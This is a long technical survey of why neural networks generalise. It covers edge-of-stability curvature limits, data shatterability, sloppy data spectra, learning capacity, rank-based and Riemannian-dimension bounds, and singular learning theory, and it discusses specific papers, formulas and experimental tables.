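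The limit is easiest to derive for a network that fits every label exactly. To find a lower bound on its largest curvature, average the output's gradient over the training inputs and take the squared length of the result. The constant β shifts every output equally, so it contributes 1 to this squared length. Unit k contributes p²m²‖wₖ‖² through vₖ, and p²vₖ²(1 + a²) through wₖ and bₖ. Since x² + y² ≥ 2xy, the unit's total contribution is at least 2·|vₖ|·‖wₖ‖·gₖ. Adding the contributions gives 1 + 2·Σ|vₖ|·‖wₖ‖·gₖ ≤ 2/η, which is the limit above with L = 0.

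Because p is squared, the limit is much looser for units that rarely fire. With η = 0.4 and an exact fit, the right side is 2. A unit that fires on half of the inputs, with m and a both 0.4, has a weight of about 0.11, so its strength can be at most about 19. Another unit might fire on only one of 2,000 inputs of length 1, with that input 0.1 past the boundary. This unit needs a strength of 10 to change the output there by 1, and the limit allows more than 50 million.

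Earlier results covered special cases. Rotem Mulayoff, Tomer Michaeli and Daniel Soudry derived a limit of this kind in 2021 for one-dimensional inputs and exact fits, and Mor Shpigel Nacson and colleagues extended it to more dimensions. In 2024, Dan Qiao and colleagues removed the exact-fit requirement for one-dimensional inputs. They proved that the gap vanishes as n grows, and that the error falls at a rate of about n^(−4/5) on an interval strictly inside the range of the data. Liang and Qiao's team later proved that, over the whole range, no method can guarantee a rate better than n^(−1/2) for functions that satisfy the weighted limit. The difference comes from the two ends of the range, where a unit can fire on very few points.

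### Deep and shallow inputs

*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) uses half-space depth to make the distinction between the middle and the ends precise for inputs of any dimension. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on either side of any flat boundary through it, counting points on the boundary as part of both sides. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 100, 10 has a depth of 10%, and the numbers in the middle have a depth of about 50%.

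An input is deep if its depth is at least some cut-off T. A unit can bend the network's output within the deep region only if its boundary passes through that region. Such a boundary has at least a share T of the data on each side, so the unit's weight gₖ cannot be tiny and its strength is limited. Every other unit is either on or off throughout the deep region, so it adds at most a constant slope there. On deep inputs, the network therefore belongs to a class of functions with an ordinary limit on total strength, and theorists already had generalisation bounds for that class.

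For shallow inputs, where a unit may fire on almost nothing, Liang and colleagues simply assume the worst possible error. With high probability, every network within the curvature limit then has a gap of at most about

(share of shallow inputs) + g(T)^(−d/(2d+3)) · n^(−(d+3)/(4d+6))

where d is the input dimension and g(T) is the smallest weight of any unit whose boundary crosses the deep region. Raising T makes more inputs shallow but increases g(T), so the best cut-off balances the two terms. The result is a uniform convergence bound, but it covers only the networks within the curvature limit, and its size depends on how the inputs are distributed.

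The same analysis led Liang and colleagues to the idea of data shatterability, which is how easily flat boundaries can divide a distribution of inputs into many small, separate pieces. This property of the data affects how easily a network trained by gradient descent can isolate its training points. It differs from VC dimension, which is a property of the model and depends on the most favourable choice of points.

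A proposed index gives a rough measure of shatterability as one divided by the average depth of an input. For inputs spread evenly over an interval, the average depth is 1/4, so the index is 4. Every point on the surface of a sphere has depth zero, because a boundary that just touches the sphere has nothing beyond it, so the index is infinite. The index works mainly for distributions that look the same in every direction. For inputs on a few lines in a high-dimensional space, it overstates how easily units can isolate them.

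### From the ball to the sphere

For n inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, Liang, Qiao and colleagues had proved a bound on the generalisation gap of order n^(−1/(2d+2)). In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes about four million times as much data. They also proved that no bound for the whole class can shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), so any such bound must depend on dimension. By contrast, networks that minimise a weight-decay objective have a gap of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it.

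In one experiment, they trained networks on 512 noisy examples of a linear rule in ten dimensions, with a noise variance of 1. After training with a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit fired on at most 10% of the inputs but kept large weights, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all units stayed active and the error was about 0.055. They named the first outcome neural shattering. Training with the large step size satisfied the curvature limit by making units fire rarely, without shrinking their weights.

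*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* treats the ball as one of a family of distributions. The share of inputs within distance t of the ball's surface is t^α, so a small α means most inputs lie near the surface. For five-dimensional inputs, the theorems give these rates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| α | Inputs within 0.1 of the surface | Guaranteed rate for the gap | Fastest rate possible for the class |
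|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% | n^(−0.14) | n^(−0.71) |
| 1.5 | 3% | n^(−0.09) | n^(−0.43) |
| 0.3 | 50% | n^(−0.03) | n^(−0.13) |
| 0.1 | 79% | n^(−0.01) | n^(−0.05) |

Both columns of rates get worse as the inputs move outwards. Better proofs might narrow the large gap between the columns. Liang and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their worst-case treatment of shallow inputs.

The last column comes from a construction that uses caps, the small pieces that flat boundaries cut off near the surface. If we choose many non-overlapping caps that each contain one training input on average, about 37% of them are empty. Two networks that differ only inside the empty caps give the same output on every training input, so we cannot calculate from the sample which is more accurate. In Gastpar and colleagues' parity example, it was likewise impossible to distinguish two very different errors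 from the sample.

On the sphere itself, the guarantee disappears. For any n distinct inputs on a sphere of radius 1 and any labels no larger than D, Liang and colleagues construct a network with at most n hidden units that fits every label exactly. Each unit points at one training input, and its boundary cuts off a cap so small that no other training input lies inside. The largest curvature of the loss is at most

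1 + (D² + 2)/n

For 2,000 inputs labelled +1 or −1, this is 1.0015, far below the limit of 5 for a step size of 0.4. Gradient descent could therefore stay at this network, even if the labels were random.

No useful bound can therefore cover all networks within the curvature limit and take the same value for every distribution. The argument is the same as for Zhang and colleagues' random labels. If the inputs lie on the sphere and coin tosses decide labels of +1 and −1, the network above has no training error. But no function can have a mean squared error below 1 on new data, and always predicting zero achieves 1. Here the argument applies to a smaller class, which contains only networks at which gradient descent could remain. A bound that depends on the distribution of the inputs can still be small for other inputs.

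The conclusion also depends on the network design. If the hidden units have no thresholds bₖ, every boundary passes through the centre of the sphere, and each unit fires on about half the inputs. Liang and colleagues note that the gap then shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/4) for inputs spread evenly over the sphere.

A network can still predict well without the guarantee. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment, the inputs lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, which have almost no deep points, yet the network's test error fell steadily with more data. The labels contained no noise, and factors other than the curvature limit also influenced which network the training produced.

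### Inputs on low-dimensional pieces

The most encouraging theorem assumes that the inputs lie on J flat pieces, each an m-dimensional ball of radius 1, and are spread evenly over each piece. The pieces can point in different directions and together fill all d dimensions. The labels may be noisy but must be bounded. With high probability, every network within the curvature limit then has a gap of at most about

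(1/η − 1/2 + 4M)^(m/(m²+4m+3)) · M² · J^(4/m) · n^(−1/(2m+4)) + M²·J/√(2n)

where M is the largest size of the labels or outputs, or 1 if that is greater. This leaves out logarithms and a constant that may depend on d. The rate depends on m, the dimension of the pieces, instead of the dimension of the space around them.

The proof uses the fact that a unit's behaviour on a piece depends only on the part of wₖ that lies along that piece. If the pieces are lines, a unit's boundary crosses each line at a single point, so the unit can only change the slope there. A unit in 500 dimensions then has no more freedom on the line than a unit in one dimension. This restriction still holds when the data includes other pieces, because if a share q of the data lies on a piece, a unit's weight in the full dataset is at least q²/√2 times its weight on that piece alone.

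For 30,000 examples, the factor n^(−1/(2m+4)) is about 0.18 when m is 1, 0.28 when m is 2 and 0.65 when m is 10. Halving the factor takes 64 times as much data for lines (m = 1) and about 17 million times as much for ten-dimensional pieces.

The other factors matter too. For 20 lines, J^(4/m) is 160,000. Liang and colleagues chose this form for simplicity, and a sharper step in their proof replaces it with 20^(5/12), or about 3.5. With a step size of 0.4 and M equal to 1, the first term is then about 0.78, before the constants and logarithms. If the labels are no larger than 1, always predicting zero already gives a mean squared error of at most 1. So even with very simple inputs and a good number of examples, the theorem guarantees little about the size of the error. It is mainly useful for showing which property of the inputs controls the rate.

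### What the experiments found

To test the rates, Liang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on noisy labels, using a step size of 0.4 and 20,000 passes through the data. They measured the error against the noiseless target at the training inputs, which shows how much noise the network has memorised but does not test it on new inputs. When the inputs lay on 20 lines in spaces of 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions, the error fell with n at nearly the same rate. When the inputs were spread evenly over a ball, the error fell more slowly with n as the dimension grew. Across the four values of α in the table, the error fell faster when more of the inputs lay away from the surface.

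Another experiment compared the sphere with a union of 20 lines, both in 50 dimensions. Each dataset had 2,000 examples, with labels from a fixed quadratic function plus noise of variance 1. Both networks had 1,024 hidden units, started from the same weights, and were trained for 10,000 passes with a step size of 0.4. In both runs, the largest curvature stayed near 5, as edge-of-stability theory predicts.

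| | Sphere | Union of 20 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Error against the noiseless target | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Share of inputs on which units fired | below 10% for most units | 10% to 40% for many units |
| Strength of the units | large for many rarely firing units | moderate |

A network that fits the noisy labels exactly has an error of about 1 against the noiseless target, because it reproduces all of the noise. With inputs on the sphere, the network fitted the noisy labels exactly before its 2,000th pass. Its many strong, rarely firing units resemble those in the theoretical construction, so gradient descent can find such solutions in practice. This is probably because once a unit fires on only a few points and fits them well, it receives almost no gradient to move it back towards the rest of the data.

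The comparison with real images is less clear-cut. Liang and colleagues took 30,000 MNIST digits and 30,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, all with 784 coordinates. They labelled both sets using the same fixed network and added noise of variance 1 to the labels. A network with 512 hidden units memorised the label noise within a few hundred steps when trained on the Gaussian inputs. On MNIST, its error against the noiseless target stayed well below the noise level and began to rise only after thousands of passes. After 5,000 passes, the error was smaller on digits with greater depth and largest on shallow ones.

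Part of this difference may come from the scale of the inputs. A Gaussian input with 784 coordinates has a length of about 28, which an MNIST image could reach only if every pixel were white. Real digits are mostly black, so their vectors are much shorter and each gradient step changes the outputs less. The kernel account also predicts that networks fit noise slowly on structured inputs. The network did eventually start to overfit MNIST with the same step size, so the curvature limit at most delayed memorisation.

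### Does a large step size always discourage memorisation?

Kwag and colleagues tested how training at the edge of stability affects different groups of images. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and trucks, using the squared loss. When the largest curvature first reached the limit of 2/η, they split the run into two copies. They halved the step size of one copy, which doubled its limit and took it away from the edge, and kept the other at the edge with the original step size. They then followed four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, typical images with wrong labels, and images shifted far from the centre of their class.

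Staying at the edge slowed learning on the typical and boundary images but sped it up on the shifted images and those with wrong labels. So in this test, the larger step size helped the network memorise errors. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, only the images with wrong labels were learned faster.

A group benefited if its gradient pointed along the most sharply curved direction and did not fade during training. When the experimenters shifted each image in a different random direction, the shifted group lost most of its advantage. Kwag and colleagues also saw signs of neural shattering in a smaller controlled experiment, where rarely active units with large weights fitted such a group. These results count against the view that a larger step size always favours the regular part of the data. They do not contradict the theorems, which limit the whole class of networks rather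 than the order in which one network learns its examples.

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* that the largest curvature often exceeds 2/η in practice. A small excess weakens the theorems only slightly, because the limit on the weights still holds with half the actual curvature in place of 1/η. Their more serious objection is that curvature at a single point cannot explain generalisation, since some flat solutions generalise badly and some sharp ones generalise well. With a large step size, training may keep moving among a set of solutions instead of settling at one point. They prove a bound for the worst network in this set, and the bound depends on the curvature in every direction.

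### Networks that do fit random labels

In Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments, networks fitted Gaussian noise faster than real photographs. Liang and colleagues use shatterability to explain why. High-dimensional Gaussian noise lies close to a sphere, where a unit can easily isolate one image, but the low-dimensional structure of photographs makes isolating one harder.

But the networks did fit random labels on real photographs almost perfectly. This is compatible with the theorems, partly because the bounds are loose. For 50,000 images on ten-dimensional pieces, the factor n^(−1/(2m+4)) is still about 0.64, so the bound still allows a lot of memorisation. No one has shown, either, that CIFAR-10 photographs lie on a small number of flat pieces.

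The choice of loss matters even more. The squared loss curves equally at every output, but the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, flattens out as the network becomes confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that this removes the protection even for one-dimensional inputs. Take n evenly spaced points with any labels of +1 and −1. They construct a network that outputs +γ or −γ at each point, always with the correct sign, and whose largest curvature is at most of order

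(n²γ + 1)·e^(−γ)

For 100 points, this is about 4.5 when γ is 10 and about 0.0004 when γ is 20, up to a constant. The network can therefore memorise random labels and still satisfy the curvature limit for any step size, as long as its predictions are confident enough. Qiao and Wang recover a guarantee if the weights are also bounded, which weight decay would encourage. Assuming the network already generalises to some extent, they prove nearly optimal error rates over the range of inputs where its predictions are uncertain.

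Most of the networks in the random-label experiments also had more than one hidden layer, unlike those in the theory. Liang and colleagues describe extending the theory to deep networks as a substantial obstacle, since nobody has worked out how the curvature limit would carry through successive layers. Each hidden layer changes the shape of the data the next one receives, so the inputs to a late layer may be easier or harder to shatter than the original images.

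## Do deep networks trained on structured data use less capacity?

The training theorems above cover networks whose weights stay close to their starting values or networks with a single hidden layer. For deep networks that learn their own features, researchers have mostly measured complexity after training. By several measures, networks trained on real data are simpler than networks trained on noise. But most of the resulting bounds are vacuous, and it is hard to tell whether the simplicity causes the low test error or only accompanies it.

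### How training on real data differs from training on noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) followed up the random-label experiments by asking whether networks memorise real data the same way they memorise noise. They trained perceptrons on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they replaced some or all of the images with Gaussian noise, or some or all of the labels with random ones.

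If a network stored its examples one by one, none should be much easier to learn than another. The team trained a perceptron for a single pass through the data, repeated this from 100 different starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. On noise images, error rates varied between examples only about as much as chance would produce. With random labels, they varied more than chance would produce but less than on real data, so the network apparently found some patterns shared between examples.

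They also measured how strongly each training image influenced the loss later in training. In a small network trained on 1,000 shrunken digits, only a few real images had a strong influence, while nearly every random example had one. This makes sense if most digits resemble others in the training set, so that changing one matters little.

As the number of examples grew, the time needed to fit noise rose faster than the time needed to fit real data. Adding hidden units also kept speeding up training on noise beyond the point where it stopped helping on real data.

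Arpit and colleagues compared the functions that the networks learned by measuring the share of validation images whose predicted class could be changed by moving each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. A high share means that the network's decision boundaries pass close to many images. The share was higher for networks trained on noise, and it rose during training on every dataset. When some labels were random, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. The share of sensitive images then rose sharply as the network fitted the wrong labels. The kernel-regime theorems predict the same order of learning, but this experiment used ordinary networks and step sizes.

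When the MNIST training set contained noise examples, larger networks had the best validation accuracy, which suggests that less capacity is not always better. Arpit and colleagues suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real digits, much as in benign overfitting. On CIFAR-10, they saw the same advantage for larger networks with noise images but not with random labels.

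They concluded that any useful notion of capacity must depend on the dataset. They based this on measurements and did not prove a theorem linking these to test error. They also said it remained unclear why networks that can fit noise find solutions that generalise. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared what separately trained networks had learned and summed up the difference as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". This also suggests that true labels lead to a smaller set of functions, although networks that get nearly everything right are bound to resemble one another.

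### Sloppy data

In many datasets, the variance of the inputs drops sharply over the first few directions and then keeps shrinking by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next. Researchers call this pattern a sloppy spectrum.

For a linear model whose loss is half the mean squared error, the matrix of curvatures (the Hessian) is exactly the correlation matrix of the inputs. If the inputs have strength λ along a direction, moving the weights a distance δ from the minimum in that direction adds λδ²/2 to the loss. For λ = 1, a move of 0.1 adds 0.005. For λ = 0.000001, the weights would have to move by 100 to add as much. Sloppy data therefore determines a few combinations of weights precisely and barely constrains the rest.

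In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) found the same pattern in deep networks. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the spectrum of the inputs resembled the spectra of the Hessian and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the weights change.

They proved two inequalities that explain part of the resemblance. One bounds the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues by the total strength of the inputs times a factor that contains the product of the layers' squared norms. The other bounds the eigenvalues of a single layer's part of the Fisher matrix by those of the signals entering that layer, times the squared norms of the later layers. The signals entering the first layer are the inputs themselves, so the data directly controls the spectrum there. For later layers, the signals have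 to be measured in the trained network.

The free directions can tighten a PAC-Bayes bound, because the posterior can spread out along them with almost no increase in training loss. Yang and colleagues define a network's effective dimensionality as the number of Hessian eigenvalues above ε/(2(n − 1)), where ε is set by the width of the prior. For a fully connected MNIST network with about 800,000 weights, it was about 2,500, or 0.3% of the weights. They obtained the resulting 32% bound on the error from a formula, without compressing the network.

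Networks trained on inputs that were not sloppy did not show these spectra and generalised poorly. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that sloppy inputs help generalisation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because shuffling the labels leaves the inputs just as sloppy. A bound computed from the trained network can still be larger for random labels, but such a bound depends on the labels as well as the inputs.

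In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Chaudhari made the stronger claim that only an "exponentially small subset of models" fits sloppy tasks. The two inequalities do not establish this, because they limit the curvature at given weights and do not count functions.

### Capacity measured from the learning curve

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimated the effective number of parameters from how quickly test loss falls as the training set grows. If U(N) is the average test loss after training on N examples, the learning capacity is

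C(N) = −N² · dU/dN

In classical statistics, a model with p well-determined parameters trained on N examples has a test loss about p/(2N) above the level it approaches as N grows, so its learning capacity C is p/2. With 1,000 parameters, C is 500, and doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples cuts the excess loss from about 0.05 to 0.025.

For each design, Chen and colleagues trained about 100 networks at each of roughly 15 sample sizes and fitted a smooth curve to the results. The table gives values for the largest samples.

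| Network and dataset | Weights | Learning capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 78,902 | 609 | 0.09 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 43,746 | 231 | 0.04 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 | 0.53 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network, WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 | 5.53 |
| LSTM, WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 | 4.86 |

The learning capacities are at most 2% of the number of weights, although the uncertainty in the MNIST estimates is nearly as large as the estimates themselves. Chen and colleagues propose choosing the network with the smallest learning capacity, which would have picked the better network on MNIST but the worse one on CIFAR-10 and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Averaged over sample sizes, the rank correlation between capacity and test loss was 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on WikiText-2.

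They also tested the effect of sloppiness directly. They drew Gaussian inputs whose variances fell off exponentially, labelled them with a fixed random network, and trained the same perceptron design for each rate of decay. As the decay became steeper, the learning capacity fell from 1,117 to 70 and the test accuracy rose from 93.7% to 98.8%.

The rank correlation between learning capacity and the PAC-Bayes effective dimensionality was 0.99 for the perceptron but only 0.2 for LeNet. Chen and colleagues calculate learning capacity from the test loss, so it describes generalisation and can't independently explain it. Their main experiments do not compare true with random labels, and learning capacity would be hard to interpret in that comparison. A network that memorises random labels does not get better with more data, so its learning capacity could be close to zero even though it has stored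 a lot of information.

### Training paths with few dimensions

Networks of very different designs also follow similar paths during training. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) describe earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 that compared snapshots of networks from throughout training, using the probabilities each snapshot assigned to the images. The networks had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights, yet a 50-dimensional map preserved 98% of the distances between snapshots, by the experimenters' measure. Since these networks could have fitted random labels, Mao and colleagues argue that the low dimension comes from the task rather than from any limit on what the networks can express.

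The mathematics has been worked out for linear regression, where paths look similar. Each path is a list of prediction errors that gradient descent shrinks at different rates along different directions. The number of dimensions a collection of these paths needs depends on how steeply the input eigenvalues fall, how large the true weights are compared with the random starting weights, and how many steps training takes.

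Suppose the eigenvalues start at 1 and each is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, times the one before. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent needs about 2/λ steps to make real progress along a direction with eigenvalue λ. After 1,000 steps it has done so along the first 13 directions, and running it for ten times as many steps adds only four or five more.

The analysis assumes that the labels follow an exact linear rule whose weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Each label is the product of these weights and the input, so most of the variation in the labels comes from the strong input directions. The labels in this model are therefore structured, as the inputs are. The results describe the shape of training paths, and Mao and colleagues would need a further argument to derive a limit on test error from them.

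### Low-rank weights

A layer's weight matrix has rank r if the layer's possible outputs, before the activation function, span an r-dimensional space. A low-rank matrix takes fewer numbers to specify, and training deep networks with weight decay tends to produce such matrices.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear network, where L matrices multiply together to form one overall matrix A. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared entries of all L matrices. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, cite a theorem that the smallest penalty with which the network can produce A is

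L · Σ σᵢ^(2/L)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of A, the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. Compare a matrix that has one singular value of 2 with a matrix that has two singular values of 1.

| Layers | Penalty for one value of 2 | Penalty for two values of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 20 |

A single layer favours the matrix of rank two, while ten layers strongly favour the matrix of rank one. As the number of layers L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every non-zero singular value, so the sum approaches the rank. Theorists have proved a similar effect in some settings for networks with activation functions. In those settings, the rank of each layer's signals approaches a single value, the bottleneck rank, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions that can represent the training data.

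Ledent and colleagues proved a generalisation bound that is tighter when the weight matrices have low rank. For a fully connected network of width W and depth L whose weight matrices have rank r, the number of examples needed is of order W·r·L², ignoring logarithms. Counting all the parameters gives about W²·L². For a width of 1,000, a depth of 10 and a rank of 10, low rank reduces the requirement from 100 million examples to one million. The bound can also handle matrices that are only approximately low rank, by giving small singular values less weight, but it then depends partly on the product of spectral norms.

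The theorem holds for any data distribution and takes the ranks as given, so it also applies to a network trained on random labels. The bound is smaller for true labels only if training on them produces matrices of lower rank. At this width and depth, even rank-one matrices give a requirement of 100,000 examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, so the order of magnitude alone would not distinguish true labels from random ones.

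### A bound based on learned features

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the rank of the signals passing through the network instead of the rank of its weights. They call a bound pointwise if each trained network gets its own complexity. Like a PAC-Bayes bound, theirs depends on how much prior probability lies close to the trained network, where two networks are close if they have similar losses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and under simplifying conditions, their result for fully connected networks is

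generalisation gap ≤ √( (1/n) · Σ (inputs + outputs of layer) · (effective dimension of the signals entering it) )

The effective dimension counts the directions in which the signals are strong enough to matter. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but it contributes only 20,000 to the sum if the signals entering it use ten directions. Li and Xu call the full version of this sum the Riemannian dimension.

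Li and Xu proved a bound without further conditions, but it depends on the signals for new data as well as for the training set, so nobody can compute it from a sample. A computable version assumes that if the training signals are weak in some direction, the signals for new data are weak in that direction too. Li and Xu say it is an open problem whether natural properties of the learned features imply this.

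Li and Xu calculated the computable version for perceptrons with nine hidden layers and for ResNets.

| Network | Parameters | Riemannian dimension | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, width 64, MNIST | 6.0 million | 64 million | 2.1 points |
| Perceptron, width 4,096, MNIST | 115 million | 48 million | 2.1 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 7.5 points |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 5.8 points |

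The Riemannian dimension fell as the networks grew, while VC dimension and parameter count rose. It was far smaller than an estimate of the VC dimension, about 1,000 times smaller for ResNet-110. But it exceeded the number of training examples, n, in every case. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives about 28 for the widest perceptron and 7 for ResNet-110, so the bounds are vacuous even before constants are included. The Riemannian dimension also exceeded the number of parameters for every network except the widest perceptron.

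Riemannian dimension had mixed success at ranking networks by gap. The network with the lower dimension had the smaller gap in only 11 of the 21 pairs among the seven perceptrons, but in 13 of the 15 pairs among the six ResNets.

The ResNet values need caution because the theorem covers only fully connected networks. In ResNet-110, most layers had an effective rank of zero, including the input layer. A rank of zero means that the formula treats every direction as negligible at the chosen precision, not that the layer ignores its input, since the network classifies photographs accurately. The formula multiplies the strength of the signals by the spectral norms of all later layers. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, so weight decay can shrink many of the weights without changing the predictions. Part of the decline with depth may therefore reflect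 smaller weights.

In Li and Xu's experiments, the Riemannian dimension rose early in training on true labels, then fell by orders of magnitude. The experiments did not include random labels. A similar fall on random labels would weaken the explanation that networks use less capacity when the data is structured.

### The local learning coefficient

The Hessian measures only the curvature of the loss, which can be zero both in a direction where the loss rises very slowly and in one where it does not rise at all. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, uses a finer measure called the local learning coefficient. Near a minimum, the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks, and λ is the coefficient. A single weight w with loss w² has a coefficient of 1/2, since w must lie within √ε of zero. With loss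 w⁴ the coefficient is 1/4, and a weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. In an ordinary statistical model with p parameters, λ is p/2, the same as the learning capacity.

The theory treats training as Bayesian updating, in which the data changes the probability of each setting of the weights. With enough data, nearly all the probability ends up near solutions with a low coefficient, because these take up more volume. This does not by itself show that networks favour simple functions and therefore generalise.

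In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) objected that a low coefficient need not mean a simple function. For example, suppose a model with one parameter c predicts (1 + c³)·x. At c = 0 it predicts x, and raising c to 0.1 only increases the slope from 1 to 1.001. At c = −1 it always predicts zero, and changing c by 0.1 moves the slope by about 0.3. The coefficient is 1/6 for the sloping line and 1/2 for the constant, so the theory favours the line, but only because of how the formula uses c.

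Skalse's example was a polynomial model with 15 parameters. Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, replied that it was not obvious which function had the lower coefficient in that example, but accepted that such models exist. He said the coefficient measures how hard a function is to represent within a particular model, and was never meant to measure absolute simplicity, such as the length of the shortest program.

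This answer defends the theory as mathematics but does not refute Skalse's main point. A low expected error under the model's own inductive biases is useful only if those biases match real-world problems. Skalse thinks they do match in neural networks because simple functions take up far more of the parameter space, which is much the same reason Wilson gives. If this is right, low coefficients would usually correspond to simple functions in neural networks, but only because of how weights map to functions, which singular learning theory does not specify. Skalse also pointed out that the theorems describe the limit of unlimited data, where classical theory already guarantees good generalisation.

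### Cause or correlation?

According to *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), learning can succeed if a low-complexity function fits the data well and the training method is biased towards low complexity. A trained network's low complexity is consistent with both conditions, but it doesn't show that either one caused the network's low test error.

Easy data could separately cause low measured complexity and low test error. If a smooth rule links images to labels, a network can learn it quickly without changing its weights along most directions in weight space, so its measured complexity is low. Its test error is also low, because many methods would find such a rule. Low complexity would then not be the cause of low test error, and forcing a network to be simpler might not improve its predictions.

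On this account, complexity should track test error across datasets, but less reliably among networks trained on the same dataset. The measurements roughly fit this pattern. Learning capacity is much lower on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-10 the better of the two networks had the higher capacity. The Riemannian dimension was little better than chance at ranking perceptrons on MNIST. It ranked the ResNets well, but they differed only in depth, so any quantity that falls steadily with depth would have ranked them well too. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that effective dimensionality tracked test error better than PAC-Bayes measures of flatness when researchers varied width and depth, which is some evidence against this account.

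Experiments that change one thing at a time would be more informative. Arpit and colleagues came close when they compared ways of regularising a network. Dropout greatly reduced how well the network fitted random labels but had little effect on its validation accuracy on real images. So the spare capacity that memorises noise had little effect on performance on real data. In their experiment with Gaussian inputs, Chen and colleagues kept the network design fixed and made the inputs sloppier, but this also made the labelling rule depend on fewer directions. To separate these two changes, one could keep the inputs the same and make the labels depend on the weak directions instead. The linear theory predicts that the network would then learn slowly, however sloppy the inputs.

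A valid bound avoids part of this difficulty because, if the measured complexity is low enough, the error must be low too, whatever made the complexity low. The 32% bound from Yang and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence than a correlation would be. When a bound is vacuous, as with the Riemannian dimension, the correlation is the only evidence.

Even a non-vacuous bound relies on measuring how simple the trained network is. To explain generalisation from the data, a theorem would have to prove that some property of the inputs and labels leads training to a simple network. Theorists have done this for the kernel regime under strong assumptions, and the work on data shatterability derives limits from the inputs for networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks that learn features, theorists have only parts of such an argument.

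Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, study a broad family of deep networks trained with weight decay. They divide the input space into cells based on the training examples and split the error on new data into three parts. The first depends on label noise and on how much the true function varies within a cell, the second on how well the network fits the training set, and the third on how much the network's output varies within a cell. A smooth network therefore generalises well only if the true function also varies little between neighbouring examples. Their limit on the network's variation depends on the gradients during training and on how the network's output scales with its weights, so it cannot be calculated from the dataset alone.
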